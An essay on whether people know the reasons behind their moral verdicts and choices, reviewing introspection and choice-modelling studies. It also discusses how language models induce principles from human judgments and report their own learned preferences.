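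The broader claim, that disgust from an unrelated source makes people judge more harshly, has not held up well. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of about fifty published and unpublished experiments that induced disgust with things like bad smells or unpleasant tastes. The average effect was only about 0.11 standard deviations, and it disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In 2020, a replication by several laboratories found no reliable sign that drinking something bitter made people more severe.

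A smell from a blocked drain therefore probably isn't why Lena condemned the man with the saucepan. We can't tell from these experiments whether disgust at his soup affected her, since that disgust comes from the act she was judging. We also can't rule out an effect as strong as the hypnotic one in people who respond unusually well to hypnosis. But to learn what influenced an ordinary participant, researchers should look first at the content of the stories.

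### When an invented reason becomes a real one

Fiery Cushman, who had earlier studied how well people could justify their verdicts, argued in a 2020 article that rationalization is rational. On his account, a person acts, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and adopts them. The explanation is false, because habit, instinct or a social norm produced the act, not reasoning. But habits and norms often contain useful information. Somebody who has learned to avoid a street may conclude that it is dangerous. She can then warn a friend or decide when the risk is worth taking, which the habit alone would not let her do. Cushman connects this with reflective equilibrium, where principles also come after judgments.

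Older experiments provide some evidence that people adopt opinions in this way. Nisbett and Wilson describe a standard procedure in which participants write an essay against their own view. Participants who believe they chose freely to write it typically move towards the position they defended, while those who wrote it under coercion or for a large payment do not. The usual explanation is that people who can't attribute the essay to pressure or money make sense of it by deciding they partly believe what they wrote.

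Suppose Ana condemned the six agents only because of the victims' distress. When a researcher asks her why, she says it was because breaking promises is wrong. That explanation is false, but she likes the principle and judges by it from then on.

| | Promise broken, nobody upset | Somebody upset, no promise | Is "breaking promises is wrong" her reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she gives the explanation | excused | condemned | no |
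| After she adopts it | condemned | excused | yes |

Her justification is now true of her new verdicts, though not of the first twelve. When she condemns an agent in a new promise story, she holds the broken promise against him and this causes her verdict, so her justification meets Davidson's conditions.

This could easily mislead someone who induces principles from all of her verdicts together. Suppose Ana judges forty new stories, ten for each combination of promise and distress, and the researcher asks for her explanation after the twentieth. If each half contains five stories of each combination, the average effect of promises is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Over all forty stories, promises and distress each have an average effect of 0.5, so she appears to give them equal weight, though she never did. Each principle matches 75% of her verdicts.

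Ana might not be able to clear up the confusion, because people can forget that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman on high school students' attitudes to busing children between districts to integrate schools. A fellow student secretly working for the researchers argued against busing in a discussion with some students who supported it, and most of them came to oppose it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions, reminding them that they would check the answers against the earlier ones. On average, the students remembered having opposed busing all along. Ana may likewise insist that she has always judged by promises.

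Adopting an invented reason can be harmful. Bortolotti (2017) argues that people who confabulate can be right about which attitude they have, but explain it in an ill-grounded way that leads them to further ill-grounded beliefs. Ana might conclude from her story about promises that she isn't swayed by tears, and stop checking whether she is. But Bortolotti also notes that people who confabulate usually lack the information they would need to explain their attitude accurately, so they could not have given a better explanation.

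Some philosophers think that giving reasons is not mainly reporting causes. The blog post *Authoring choices and constructing the self* cites Richard Moran's view that when we give what we take to be our best reasons for an attitude, we contribute to a distinctively first-personal kind of self-knowledge, which he calls authorship. On this view, Ana commits herself when she cites the promise, and others can hold her to that commitment the next time somebody breaks a promise. That may well be what matters most to a friend who wants to know where she stands, but it doesn't change what made her condemn the first six people.

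To find out whether people invent a reason when they explain themselves or report one they already had, a researcher could ask half of the participants to explain their verdicts after twenty stories and let the other half continue. If promises then count for more only among those who explained, explaining probably caused the change. Some of them may still have cared a little about promises from the start and become more consistent once they had put it into words. Their first twenty verdicts are too few to rule this out, because twenty stories let the researcher estimate one person's average effect only to within about 0.33, so a slight concern for promises would look the same as none.

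## Evidence that people know what moved them

Nisbett and Wilson picked situations likely to produce mistakes, so their experiments can't show how often people are right about what influenced them. To find that out, researchers have to measure how much each feature of an option counted in someone's choices and compare that with how much the person says it counted.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this in two studies of choices between homes to rent and a third of choices between films. They recruited 300 people online for each study and excluded those who were inattentive or didn't follow the task, which left 235 to 251 per study.

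1. Each participant saw two options described in a table of nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, and picked one. They did this 100 times, with different values for the attributes each time, and had to wait seven seconds before each choice. In the film study, they later had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had picked.
2. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from not at all to completely. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.
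3. The researchers fitted equations to the 100 choices to estimate how much weight each attribute had carried.
4. For each participant, they calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones.

The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. Morris and colleagues also described the homes studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the result. Their average guess was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which three of them gave.

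### Fitting the method before the weights

Two people can care about the same things and still choose differently. Suppose Paula compares two homes on size, kitchen and quiet, scoring each from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and home B scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6.

| How Paula chooses | Home A | Home B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights size at 0.5, kitchen at 0.4 and quiet at 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.52 | A |
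| Gives all three the same weight | 1.7 | 1.4 | A |
| Looks only at size | 0.9 | 0.2 | A |
| Counts the features on which each home is better | 1 | 2 | B |

Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everybody used the method in the top row, which decision theorists regard as the rational one. This mistaken assumption could make an accurate report look false. Suppose that Paula counts, and truthfully says that the kitchen and the size mattered equally to her. In the homes she sees, the kitchens usually differ by 0.2 and the sizes by 0.8. Because a small advantage in the kitchen sways her as much as a large advantage in size, a top-row equation must give the kitchen four times the weight (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8). Anyone who trusted the equation would conclude that Paula doesn't know her own priorities.

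Morris and colleagues therefore estimated each person's method along with the weights. They considered three shortcuts: using a single attribute, giving every attribute that counts the same weight, and noting only which option is better on each attribute. Combinations of these shortcuts, plus the rational method, which uses none of them, give six possible methods. Only 40% of participants used the rational method. When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they knew, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

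This probably explains some of the poor insight that older studies found, but nobody can say how much. Those studies also used small groups of undergraduates and asked their questions differently.

One objection is that the task was too easy for some participants. About half of those choosing homes, and 15% of those choosing films, used a single attribute and could get a near-perfect correlation just by naming it. Without these participants, the average correlations were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Another objection is that people might know what they ignored but not how they weighed the rest. Counting only the three attributes that mattered most to each person, the averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, so film choosers knew noticeably less about the finer weighting, but they still knew something about it.

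People were worse at describing their method. They reported the right combination of shortcuts 35% and 36% of the time for homes and 47% for films, compared with about 17% by guessing. The decision scientists had predicted 36% for homes, which was almost exactly right, but they had underestimated how well people know what they care about.

### Outsiders who saw every choice

Morris and colleagues also compared participants' reports with observers' guesses, as Nisbett and Bellows had, but gave the observers much more information. Each observer went through one earlier participant's 100 choices and had to click on the option that person had picked each time. The observer then estimated the weights and method that person had used and earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not been offered.

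The observers' reports still correlated less well with the fitted weights, at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants who had made the choices. If participants had only inferred their weights from their own choices, or from common ideas about what people want in a home, the observers should have done as well.

The participants may have relied on private knowledge rather than introspection. Paula, for example, may have learned years ago that she hates small homes, which an observer couldn't know. Morris and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. Observers who resembled their partner in age, sex and similar respects did no better than others, and participants with more experience of renting homes or picking films reported their weights no more accurately. The researchers accept that this evidence isn't conclusive, and suggest changing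 people's weights with a subtle visual cue, whose effect nobody would foresee, and checking whether the reports change too. A stranger's choices, which observers copied by clicking the button that person had picked, may also be harder to remember than one's own.

Where the knowledge comes from matters less for checking an induced principle, because either way the person has information about her choices that an outsider who studies all of them doesn't have. But the observers still reached 0.63, so an outsider can learn a lot from the choices alone.

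Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured attention, reasoning ability and how much insight people thought they had into themselves, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. So a researcher would learn little about whether to believe Ana's account of the promises by asking her whether she usually knows her own mind.

### Fourteen choices instead of a hundred

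Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, worried that making a hundred choices tires people and pushes them towards simple rules. They call their method the Knowledge of Weights paradigm. Participants made 14 choices, each between three options with six attributes. A statistical model estimated how much value a person placed on each level of an attribute, using the whole group's choices to steady the estimates for each individual. The weight of attribute *j* is then

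100 × (max *U*ⱼ − min *U*ⱼ) / Σᵢ (max *U*ᵢ − min *U*ᵢ),

where *U*ⱼ are the values of its levels. If a home with the best commute is worth 3 points more to Paula than one with the worst, and the same ranges for all six attributes add up to 12, the commute has a weight of 25%. Participants divided 100% among the attributes to report the weights they thought they had used.

Cash and Oppenheimer found that reported and fitted weights correlated at about 0.5 across choices of homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners. This is much lower than the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues compared nine attributes within one person, so somebody can do well partly by knowing which attributes almost everyone cares about more. That knowledge gives no advantage in Cash and Oppenheimer's study, which compared about 200 people on one attribute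 at a time, testing, for example, whether those who said they cared most about the commute really did.

Fourteen choices also give only rough estimates. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people with perfect self-knowledge, who chose exactly according to the weights they had reported, and even they scored only 0.59 to 0.65. Real people scored lower in every domain, though by this measure the gap was clearly more than chance only for homes. The gap was clear in every domain when measured by how often reported and fitted weights implied different choices, which was 14% to 17% of cases for real people and 6% to 7% for simulated ones.

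The most useful result for principle induction comes from 239 people who did the homes task twice, a day or two apart. The weights they reported the first time predicted their second set of choices almost as well as weights fitted to their first set (81.5% against 83.6%, where guessing would have given 33%). Reporting their weights may have made some of them choose more consistently the second time, and Cash and Oppenheimer had no observers for comparison.

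A third study used pop songs, described by features such as tempo and decade. Reported and fitted weights correlated at only 0.39, though participants were about as confident in their reports as people had been about homes or jobs. Participants also chose among descriptions of three real songs, then listened to all three. Only 40% had picked the song they ended up liking best, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants whose reported weights were further from their fitted ones tended to lose more enjoyment through their choice, but the relationship was weak and Cash and Oppenheimer had not planned the main version of the analysis. Knowing what you respond to in a table of features is evidently different from knowing what you respond to in a song. Similarly, Ana may know what she minds in short written stories and be wrong about what she minds in her friends.

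### When the answer reflects on the person

Nobody is ashamed of caring about kitchens, but people may want to believe that they care about others. Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, offered participants 52 choices between money for themselves and money for a charity. Their model of these choices is

Δ*V* = *s* − *αc*,

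where *s* is the amount for the participant, *c* the amount for the charity and *α* how much the participant values a dollar for the charity relative to a dollar of their own. Someone with an *α* of 0.5 gives up $10 only if the charity would get more than $20. Another 52 choices were between two kinds of gift card. Participants also reported how much they had wanted each reward relative to the other.

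Reported and fitted preferences correlated at between 0.83 and 0.90. The reports included those of 30 people who had also answered before making any choices. They could not have inferred those earlier answers from their choices, but they may have tried to choose consistently with them.

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, a larger follow-up, describes five experiments with 2,191 people. Again, people's reports of how much they wanted different outcomes correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than observers' reports. In two of the experiments, the researchers shifted people's preferences about benefiting others, and the reports changed accordingly. This tests self-knowledge better than a single comparison does, because someone repeating a settled idea of herself would have given the same answer both times.

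The researchers also found that people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to distort how much they had wanted to benefit others. This is worrying for moral verdicts, because people could be accurate about everything except the feature that a researcher most wants to know about. Ruth thinks that a manager should treat friends and strangers alike, so she has most reason to misreport the influence of friendship. A reader who thinks a victim's crying should not affect a fair judgment may play down how much the crying influenced them.

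Even an accurate report of a preference may not reveal the reason for it. Suppose two people each value a dollar for a charity half as much as a dollar for themselves. One wants to help flood victims, and the other wants the researcher to think well of him. Both can correctly report how strongly they wanted the charity to get the money, and the fitted *α* is the same for both. The weights in all these studies show which features made a difference, but not why those features mattered to people.

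### Reports made while thinking

In the studies of homes and films, participants reported their weights only after they had finished choosing. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distrusted reports made afterwards. In the 1980s they responded to Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of when people can report their thoughts. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) summarises the theory before testing it.

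1. People can report accurately what is in their short-term memory at that moment.
2. If those thoughts are already in words, saying them aloud shouldn't alter them, though it may slow the person down.
3. Saying them aloud may interfere if the person has to put pictures into words, or needs all of her memory for the task. Steps that she performs automatically leave little in memory to report.
4. Asking her to explain her thoughts, and not just report them, invites her to theorise about herself.
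5. Once she has finished, she forgets some of what she thought and may fill the gaps with things she never thought.

On this view, the researcher should ask Ana to say whatever goes through her mind as she reads, and never ask why.

Russo and colleagues tested this on 24 students, who solved anagrams and picture puzzles, added three numbers in their heads, and chose the better of two gambles. Some worked silently, and some thought aloud. Others worked silently, were then shown either only their answer, the problem, or the problem and a replay of their eye movements, and reported what they had thought.

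Thinking aloud changed accuracy on two of the tasks, raising the share of right answers on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowering it on addition by 14. The theory allows for the loss on addition because that task needs a lot of memory. But the gambles met the theory's conditions for thinking aloud to have no effect on accuracy, while the picture puzzles didn't meet them and showed no reliable change. The students may have tried harder on the gambles because somebody was listening. Each figure came from only six students, so differences in ability may also have contributed. Russo and colleagues recommend comparing people who think aloud with a silent group each time, since theory can't yet predict when thinking aloud will affect performance.

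Their results support Ericsson and Simon's distrust of later reports. Students who saw only their answer gave fewer statements in every task, from 25% fewer for addition to 74% fewer for the picture puzzles. On the gambles they forgot about half of their early steps but none of their final ones. Students who saw the problem again reported much more, but they probably reconstructed some of it. On addition they averaged 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 for students who thought aloud. The paper's text calls this a 32% fall, but its own figures show a rise. These students may have remembered steps that the others hadn't mentioned, but they could also have looked at the sum and worked out how they must have done it.

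A researcher who hands Ana a story and asks why she condemned the agent takes the same risk. Taking the story away and asking immediately after her verdict would be safer, but her answer would be shorter. Thinking aloud might change her verdict, as it changed the choices between gambles. The experiments that Kara-Yakoubian describes don't count against Ericsson and Simon, because the participants had to look for reasons and not just report their thoughts.

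People may also have few conscious thoughts to report when they reach a moral verdict. Someone who reads that a man was pushed off a footbridge may think only "that's horrible." If she says so, she reports her thought accurately without mentioning that the agent used his own muscles.

Reports about homes were probably so accurate after 100 choices because people had to remember a general preference, not the steps of any one choice. Paula may forget the 37th pair of homes and still know that she kept choosing the quieter one. Similarly, the students who worked on the gambles remembered their conclusions but forgot the early steps. So Ana may be better at saying what she minded across forty stories than what she minded in the eleventh. But a question about all forty is also easier to answer from her general opinion of herself, which is why the comparison with observers is important.

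### Why people knew about homes but not stockings

Morris and colleagues could not have detected the shoppers' mistake about position in their participants. They shuffled the order of the options, excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, and did not include position among the nine attributes. A participant who slightly favoured the home on the left could have reported her weights for size and traffic perfectly without noticing that preference. People can therefore know well how much the features they are considering count, yet be unaware of an influence they are not considering.

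The table and the questions also named every attribute, so participants only had to rate each one. Paula might not have mentioned traffic if someone had simply asked how she chose. Morris and colleagues first asked participants to describe their choices in their own words, but did not analyse these answers in the paper.

Naming the features can't be the whole explanation, because Nisbett and Bellows also asked about the job applicant's features by name, and their readers were still mostly wrong. But each reader had seen only one file, so to report the effect of the spilled coffee, readers would have had to know how they would have judged the same woman without the spill. Someone who chooses between 100 pairs of homes sees size and traffic change repeatedly, and can notice what she chooses when they conflict.

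Attention probably helps as well. Morris and colleagues told people in advance to watch how they were choosing, while the shoppers thought they were answering a consumer survey and were asked for reasons only afterwards. People who defended reversed survey answers were also working from a false record of their answers. Morris and colleagues suspect that differences in attention to one's own thinking may also explain why some participants knew themselves much better than others, but they haven't tested this.

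The homes task may also have encouraged people to adopt a rule. Faced with 100 similar tables, a participant may decide to go by price and ignore the rest. She will then know her rule, since she chose it, and it guides her choices in Quine's demanding sense. This is plausible because so many participants used a single attribute. People who used several attributes still reported them well, so deliberate simplification doesn't explain all of the accuracy. But the results are stronger evidence about features that people consciously use than about features that affect them in other ways.

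### The same test with moral verdicts

None of these studies asked for moral verdicts. The closest evidence comes from Cushman, Young and Hauser, whose participants could state the action principle far more often than the intention principle. This fits the idea that people know about the features they use in thinking. It also suggests that, for moral verdicts, an average like the 0.80 for homes might hide good knowledge of some features and almost none of others.

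Ana could take a moral version of the test. It would need more than two features, because a correlation between two pairs of numbers is always 1 or −1 unless either pair is tied. The researcher might write 100 stories that vary nine features, including broken promises, distress, lies and whether the agent used force. At half a minute per story, Ana would need about 50 minutes. The researcher would then ask her what she had held against the agents, first in her own words and then by rating each feature. A paid observer who had seen all the stories and verdicts would answer the same questions about Ana. If Ana named promises unprompted, the researcher could be more confident that she had them in mind. If she recognised them only on the list, she might have been picking the most respectable item.

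Researchers who test whether people know their own reasons need to word their questions carefully. *Awareness of Unawareness* argues that people who explain their judgments, especially moral ones, need not believe they are reporting what they found by introspection. If somebody asks Ana why it was wrong to go to the beach, she may answer with the best argument against it, which is a normative reason, without claiming that this argument moved her. It would be a mistake to count her answer as a failure of self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues avoided this mistake by asking people how much they had cared about each attribute when they chose.

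Her answers could also help when there are too few verdicts. From Ana's forty stories, the researcher could only estimate that the effect of distress was between zero and about 0.4. If she says that the tears hardly mattered, and a test like this one has shown that she reports such things accurately, the lower end of the range becomes more likely. If the test has shown that she plays down tears whenever they affect her, her answer should count for very little, and the researcher will need more stories.

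## Language models as outside interpreters of verdicts

A language model that induces principles from Ana's verdicts has the same information as a person trying to work out what she held against the agents. Both see the stories and her answers, but not her thoughts. Human observers did this kind of inference fairly well for choices of homes and films, though not as well as the people who had made the choices.

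### A prompt that assumes a reason

Clifford and colleagues prompted models to induce principles from a pair of chatbot answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. They told the model it was an expert in "reverse-engineering human judgment" and asked for several principles "explaining why Response A was preferred over Response B". Each principle could have at most 20 words and had to describe a different aspect of quality.

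The prompt's wording presupposes that the annotator had a reason, that it lies in a difference between the two texts, and that someone could state it in 20 words. If the annotator had just one reason, most of the model's suggestions must be wrong, and if she clicked the wrong button, all of them are. The prompt doesn't let the model answer that there may have been no reason.

Wrong suggestions do little harm if later steps remove them. But the refined version of the method keeps searching until it has 50 principles, so it never returns just two or three, even when a set of choices supports no more than that. The rewriting step can also add exceptions to make a principle fit choices it had predicted wrongly. Suppose Ana misreads the story about the last free seat on the train, thinks that the man pushed somebody aside, and condemns him. The model would then have to reword a principle to cover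 him, and her misreading would become part of her supposed morality.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes predicting a decision, writing a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. One program could predict choices and another could add persuasive reasons afterwards, and together they would look successful without having explained anything. Wang suggests withholding or swapping the outcomes to see how the explanations change. A researcher could shuffle Ana's verdicts among the stories and run the same prompt. Any reason the model then gives for a verdict is one that nobody had, much like the reasons people gave for survey answers that Hall and colleagues had reversed. If the model's reasons for the real verdicts are no more specific or convincing than these, their fluency is no evidence that they are right.

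### Reasons that anyone would expect

Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their judgments by picking an influence that seems plausible. A model can do the same for Ana. Its training text contains many reasons for condemning people, and it can repeat a common one without using anything specific to her.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found that models can share people's verdicts but attribute different motives. People and five models judged a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. On a six-point scale, people rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher if he reported the fraud, and every model also rated it higher. People thought that reporting showed a stronger sense of duty and somewhat more hostility, but no greater wish to help others. All five models rated his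 wish to help others higher if he reported, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. A model with this tendency could easily induce "helping others is good" from people's approval of the doctor, when most of them had seen him as doing his duty. The models answered in place of participants and did not explain participants' verdicts, so the results are evidence of a general tendency but not of mistakes in induction.

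Models may also repeat the reasons that a text suggests. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) compares reasons that researchers took from people's comments on product ideas with reasons that a language model simulated. People's own reasons predicted their responses best, and the simulated ones often made the predictions worse. One person doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her well enough, but a model may count the natural ingredients in the product's favour because the description presents them as a benefit. Similarly, if a vignette dwells on the brother's tears, a model may say that Ana condemned his sister for making him cry.

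Models can also get the style of people's reasons wrong. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), 13 models justified their own answers to moral dilemmas almost entirely in the language of Kohlberg's highest stages, and in nearly the same way from one dilemma to the next. Most people don't talk like that, so if Ana condemned the sister because "you just don't do that to family", a model might well turn this into a principle about mutual trust.

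### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Ruth may not want to admit that she goes easy on friends, but a model has no self-image to protect and can propose that principle as readily as any other. It may still favour flattering explanations, as the five models' interpretation of the doctor suggests.

Researchers can also test a model far more thoroughly than a person, including on people whose preferences the researchers already know. In the flight-recommendation task used in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), the user's preferences are fixed but hidden from the model. After each round the model is shown which flight the user liked best, and researchers can compare its recommendations with those of a program that updates its beliefs optimally.

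Finally, a researcher can ask a model for rival principles and have it weigh them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes several hypotheses about what an agent wants, estimates how likely the agent's actions would be under each, and updates their probabilities. For Ana, the calculation would be

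P(promise | verdicts) / P(distress | verdicts) = [P(promise) / P(distress)] × Π [P(*v*ᵢ | promise) / P(*v*ᵢ | distress)],

where "promise" and "distress" stand for the hypotheses that she judges by one or the other, and *v*ᵢ is her verdict on story *i*. Her first twelve verdicts are equally likely under both hypotheses, so every ratio in the product is 1. If the model starts out thinking distress three times as likely as promises, it will think the same after reading all twelve verdicts. Its answer then comes entirely from its general view of why people condemn each other.

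Suppose the odds are three to one that Ana judges by distress rather than by promises. One new story, about a broken promise that leaves everyone cheerful, could reverse those odds. Say the chance that she condemns the agent is 90% if she judges by promises and 10% if she judges by distress. If she condemns him, the odds become three to one that she judges by promises. So it is more useful to ask a model for two principles that fit her verdicts, and a story for which they predict different verdicts, than to ask it why she judged as she did.

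However, a model doesn't have whatever private access people have to their own reasons. Omar may know that he was thinking only of the colleague who took the blame for the treasurer's theft, but no outsider could learn this from his four verdicts.

### Models that report their own preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe what drives their own choices. They invented 100 agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. To instill these preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they trained the models on 50 choices by each agent, without showing them the weights.

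To see what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices for each agent and fitted equations to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the original ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They then trained the models further on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations between reported and fitted weights.

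| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training also helped with 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not taught the models. The models chose based on their own idea of what, say, Jean Valjean would want, and the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

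In one respect, this test is cleaner than those on people. Someone who says she cares about a quiet street may only be repeating what most people want, but no one could guess random weights. The models also couldn't have inferred their preferences from their earlier choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue similarly in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model may be retrieving a stored fact about itself rather than monitoring how it decides. They add that the weights were private only in a limited sense, since anyone who can sample enough of a model's choices can estimate them, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

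The study provides little evidence about how well a model can interpret Ana, because the model that reported Macbeth's preferences had those preferences itself, and a model interpreting Ana would not have hers. The original models were closer to outside observers, but they had not seen any of the choices, and their common-sense guesses were almost useless. Common sense would probably do better with Ana, because her preferences aren't random, but then it would be harder to tell whether a correct answer came from her verdicts or from a good guess about people in general.

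A researcher might instead train a model on Ana's verdicts and ask it what it weighs. The model could make errors both in learning her preferences and in reporting them. If the two kinds of error were unrelated and as large as in GPT-4o before the further training, the model's reports would correlate with her real weights at only about 0.84 × 0.54 = 0.45. Fitting an equation to her verdicts would be simpler and probably more accurate. And if the model had learned from only her first twelve verdicts, it might have come to rely on distress, and an accurate report of this would describe the model rather than Ana.

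Such a model could still suggest ideas for new studies with people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that researchers can examine the internal workings of a model trained on human behaviour, which they can't do with a participant, and use what they find to design those studies.

### A three-way test

The induced principle and the stated justification are two accounts of the same verdicts, and either could sound plausible without giving the person's actual reasons. We can check both independently by measuring which features of a case change the person's verdicts. For Ana, the test would go as follows.

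1. Ana judges a first set of stories, and a model induces principles from her verdicts.
2. She judges new stories in which the researcher varies the features in those principles, and others she might mention, independently of one another.
3. The researcher asks what she held against the agents, first one story at a time and then in general.
4. If she names a feature that the stories did not vary, the researcher writes more stories.
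5. The researcher compares both accounts with the measured effects, and only then shows her the induced principles.

The order matters because giving reasons can change later verdicts, and reading a model's reasons can change a person's own. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions. Reading rationales written by language models changed how plausible people found the answers, and sometimes made implausible answers seem more plausible. If Ana read "causing distress is wrong" before she explained herself, her explanation would no longer be independent of the model's.

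Suppose the model induced "causing distress is wrong" from the first twelve verdicts, and Ana says she objected to the broken promises. In her forty new stories, broken promises had an average effect of 0.65, and distress had 0.15. Ana named only the larger factor, while the model's principle includes only the smaller one, even though that principle fitted all twelve verdicts.

To score an account that is partly right, the researcher can calculate how much of the total effect it captures:

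captured share = (sum of the effects of the features it names) / (sum of the effects of all the features tested),

ignoring the signs of the effects. Ana's justification captures 0.65 / 0.80, or 81%, and the induced principle captures 19%. These figures are rough, since each effect has a margin of error of about 0.23. But even if the effect of promises were as low as 0.42 and that of distress as high as 0.38, Ana's justification would still capture slightly more than half.

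An account that named every feature would capture 100%, so the researcher should also count how many of the named features have no detectable effect. The measure also fails where features work only in combination, as with the runner who stays home if it is hot or raining but not both. In such cases, the researcher should compare an account's predictions with the verdicts for each combination of features.

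It is also hard to compare principles that are worded differently. Suppose the model had proposed "letting people down is wrong". Readers who don't know Ana's verdicts could mark the stories to which this applies. If they mark 18 of the 20 stories with a broken promise and 6 of the others, the Jaccard index is 18 / 26, or about 0.69. The researcher should then look at Ana's verdicts on the eight stories where the principles differ. Clifford and colleagues found that two models agreed on whether a principle applied to a pair of answers only about 83% of the time, so people may be better than a single model for marking the stories.

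### Reading the disagreements

The pattern of agreement for each feature suggests different explanations.

| Does it change her verdicts? | Does she name it? | Does the model name it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | It is one of her reasons |
| yes | yes | no | It is one of her reasons, and the model missed it |
| yes | no | yes | It influences her without her knowing it, or she won't admit it |
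| no | yes | yes | It is a reason that anyone would expect |
| no | yes | no | She invented it, or gave the best argument instead of her own reason |
| no | no | yes | It went along with something else in the first stories |

The fourth row is the easiest to misread, because agreement between the person and the model does not necessarily confirm the person's reasons. The readers who judged the job applicant agreed with outside observers even where both were wrong. A person and a model may likewise both be drawing on common sense.

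A "no" in the first column can also be wrong. The person may have had two sufficient reasons, as Omar may have, or the stories may have been so extreme that nothing would have changed the verdict. The researcher should check for both possibilities before concluding that Ana made up a reason.

Even a "yes" in all three columns leaves some doubt about whether she held the feature against the agents. Her own account is the best available evidence on that, as long as the measurements support it. They support Ana's account of promises. For distress, the researcher needs more stories to find out whether the effect is real. If it is, the researcher can ask her whether tears make a broken promise worse. If she says yes, distress may be a minor reason she forgot to mention, or one she adopted when asked. If she says tears shouldn't count, the induced principle describes an influence she rejects.

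Now suppose that all three disagree. Ana cites promises, the model's answer is distress, and the measurements show that she mainly condemns men. The researcher should first check whether the new stories differ from the ones the model saw, and ask Ana to judge some of the first stories again, since she may have changed her mind between the two sets. If the result holds, the researcher should use the measurements to predict her next verdicts on similar stories. Averaging the three answers would produce a principle that nobody has any evidence for. The agent's sex would be an operative factor, but no one should call it her reason unless she regards it as a point against him. The researcher would have to report that none of the principles tested was her reason.

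### Studies that come close

Cushman, Young and Hauser compared measured factors with the justifications participants gave, but nobody induced principles from those participants' verdicts. He et al. tested model-written explanations by changing the features mentioned in those explanations, but the verdicts came from reward models rather than people.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, brought induced factors and people's own views together. A language model first listed reasons for choosing each of two options in moral dilemmas, without seeing what anybody had chosen. It condensed them into ten dimensions, such as whether an action keeps personal matters private. After each choice, the program showed participants what it would infer about them, and they could confirm, remove or change the inference. To estimate the weights *θ* that a participant gives the dimensions,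 the method minimises

−Σ log P(choice | *θ*) + (*λ*/2)‖*θ*‖² + (*μ*/2)‖*θ* − *θ̄*‖²,

where *θ̄* stands for the weights that the participant's corrections imply and *μ* controls how much those corrections count. The middle term keeps the weights small so that the method doesn't read too much into a few choices.

In an experiment with 450 people, the corrections improved predictions of held-out moral choices. This is good evidence that people can add information about their choices that a model doesn't get from the choices alone. Asking for reasons on both sides is a sensible alternative to a prompt that presupposes why someone chose as they did.

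But participants reacted to the program's suggestions instead of giving their own reasons first, so some may have accepted a suggestion because it sounded right. They could also correct only what the program showed them. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, the dimensions captured roughly 14% to 17% of the variation between the options, as a language model represents them, so someone influenced by anything else would have had no matching suggestion to confirm. And when features tend to occur together in the dilemmas, predicting held-out choices doesn't show which of them people were responding to. A version with controlled stories, in which participants gave their reasons before seeing any suggestions, would come much closer to the three-way test.
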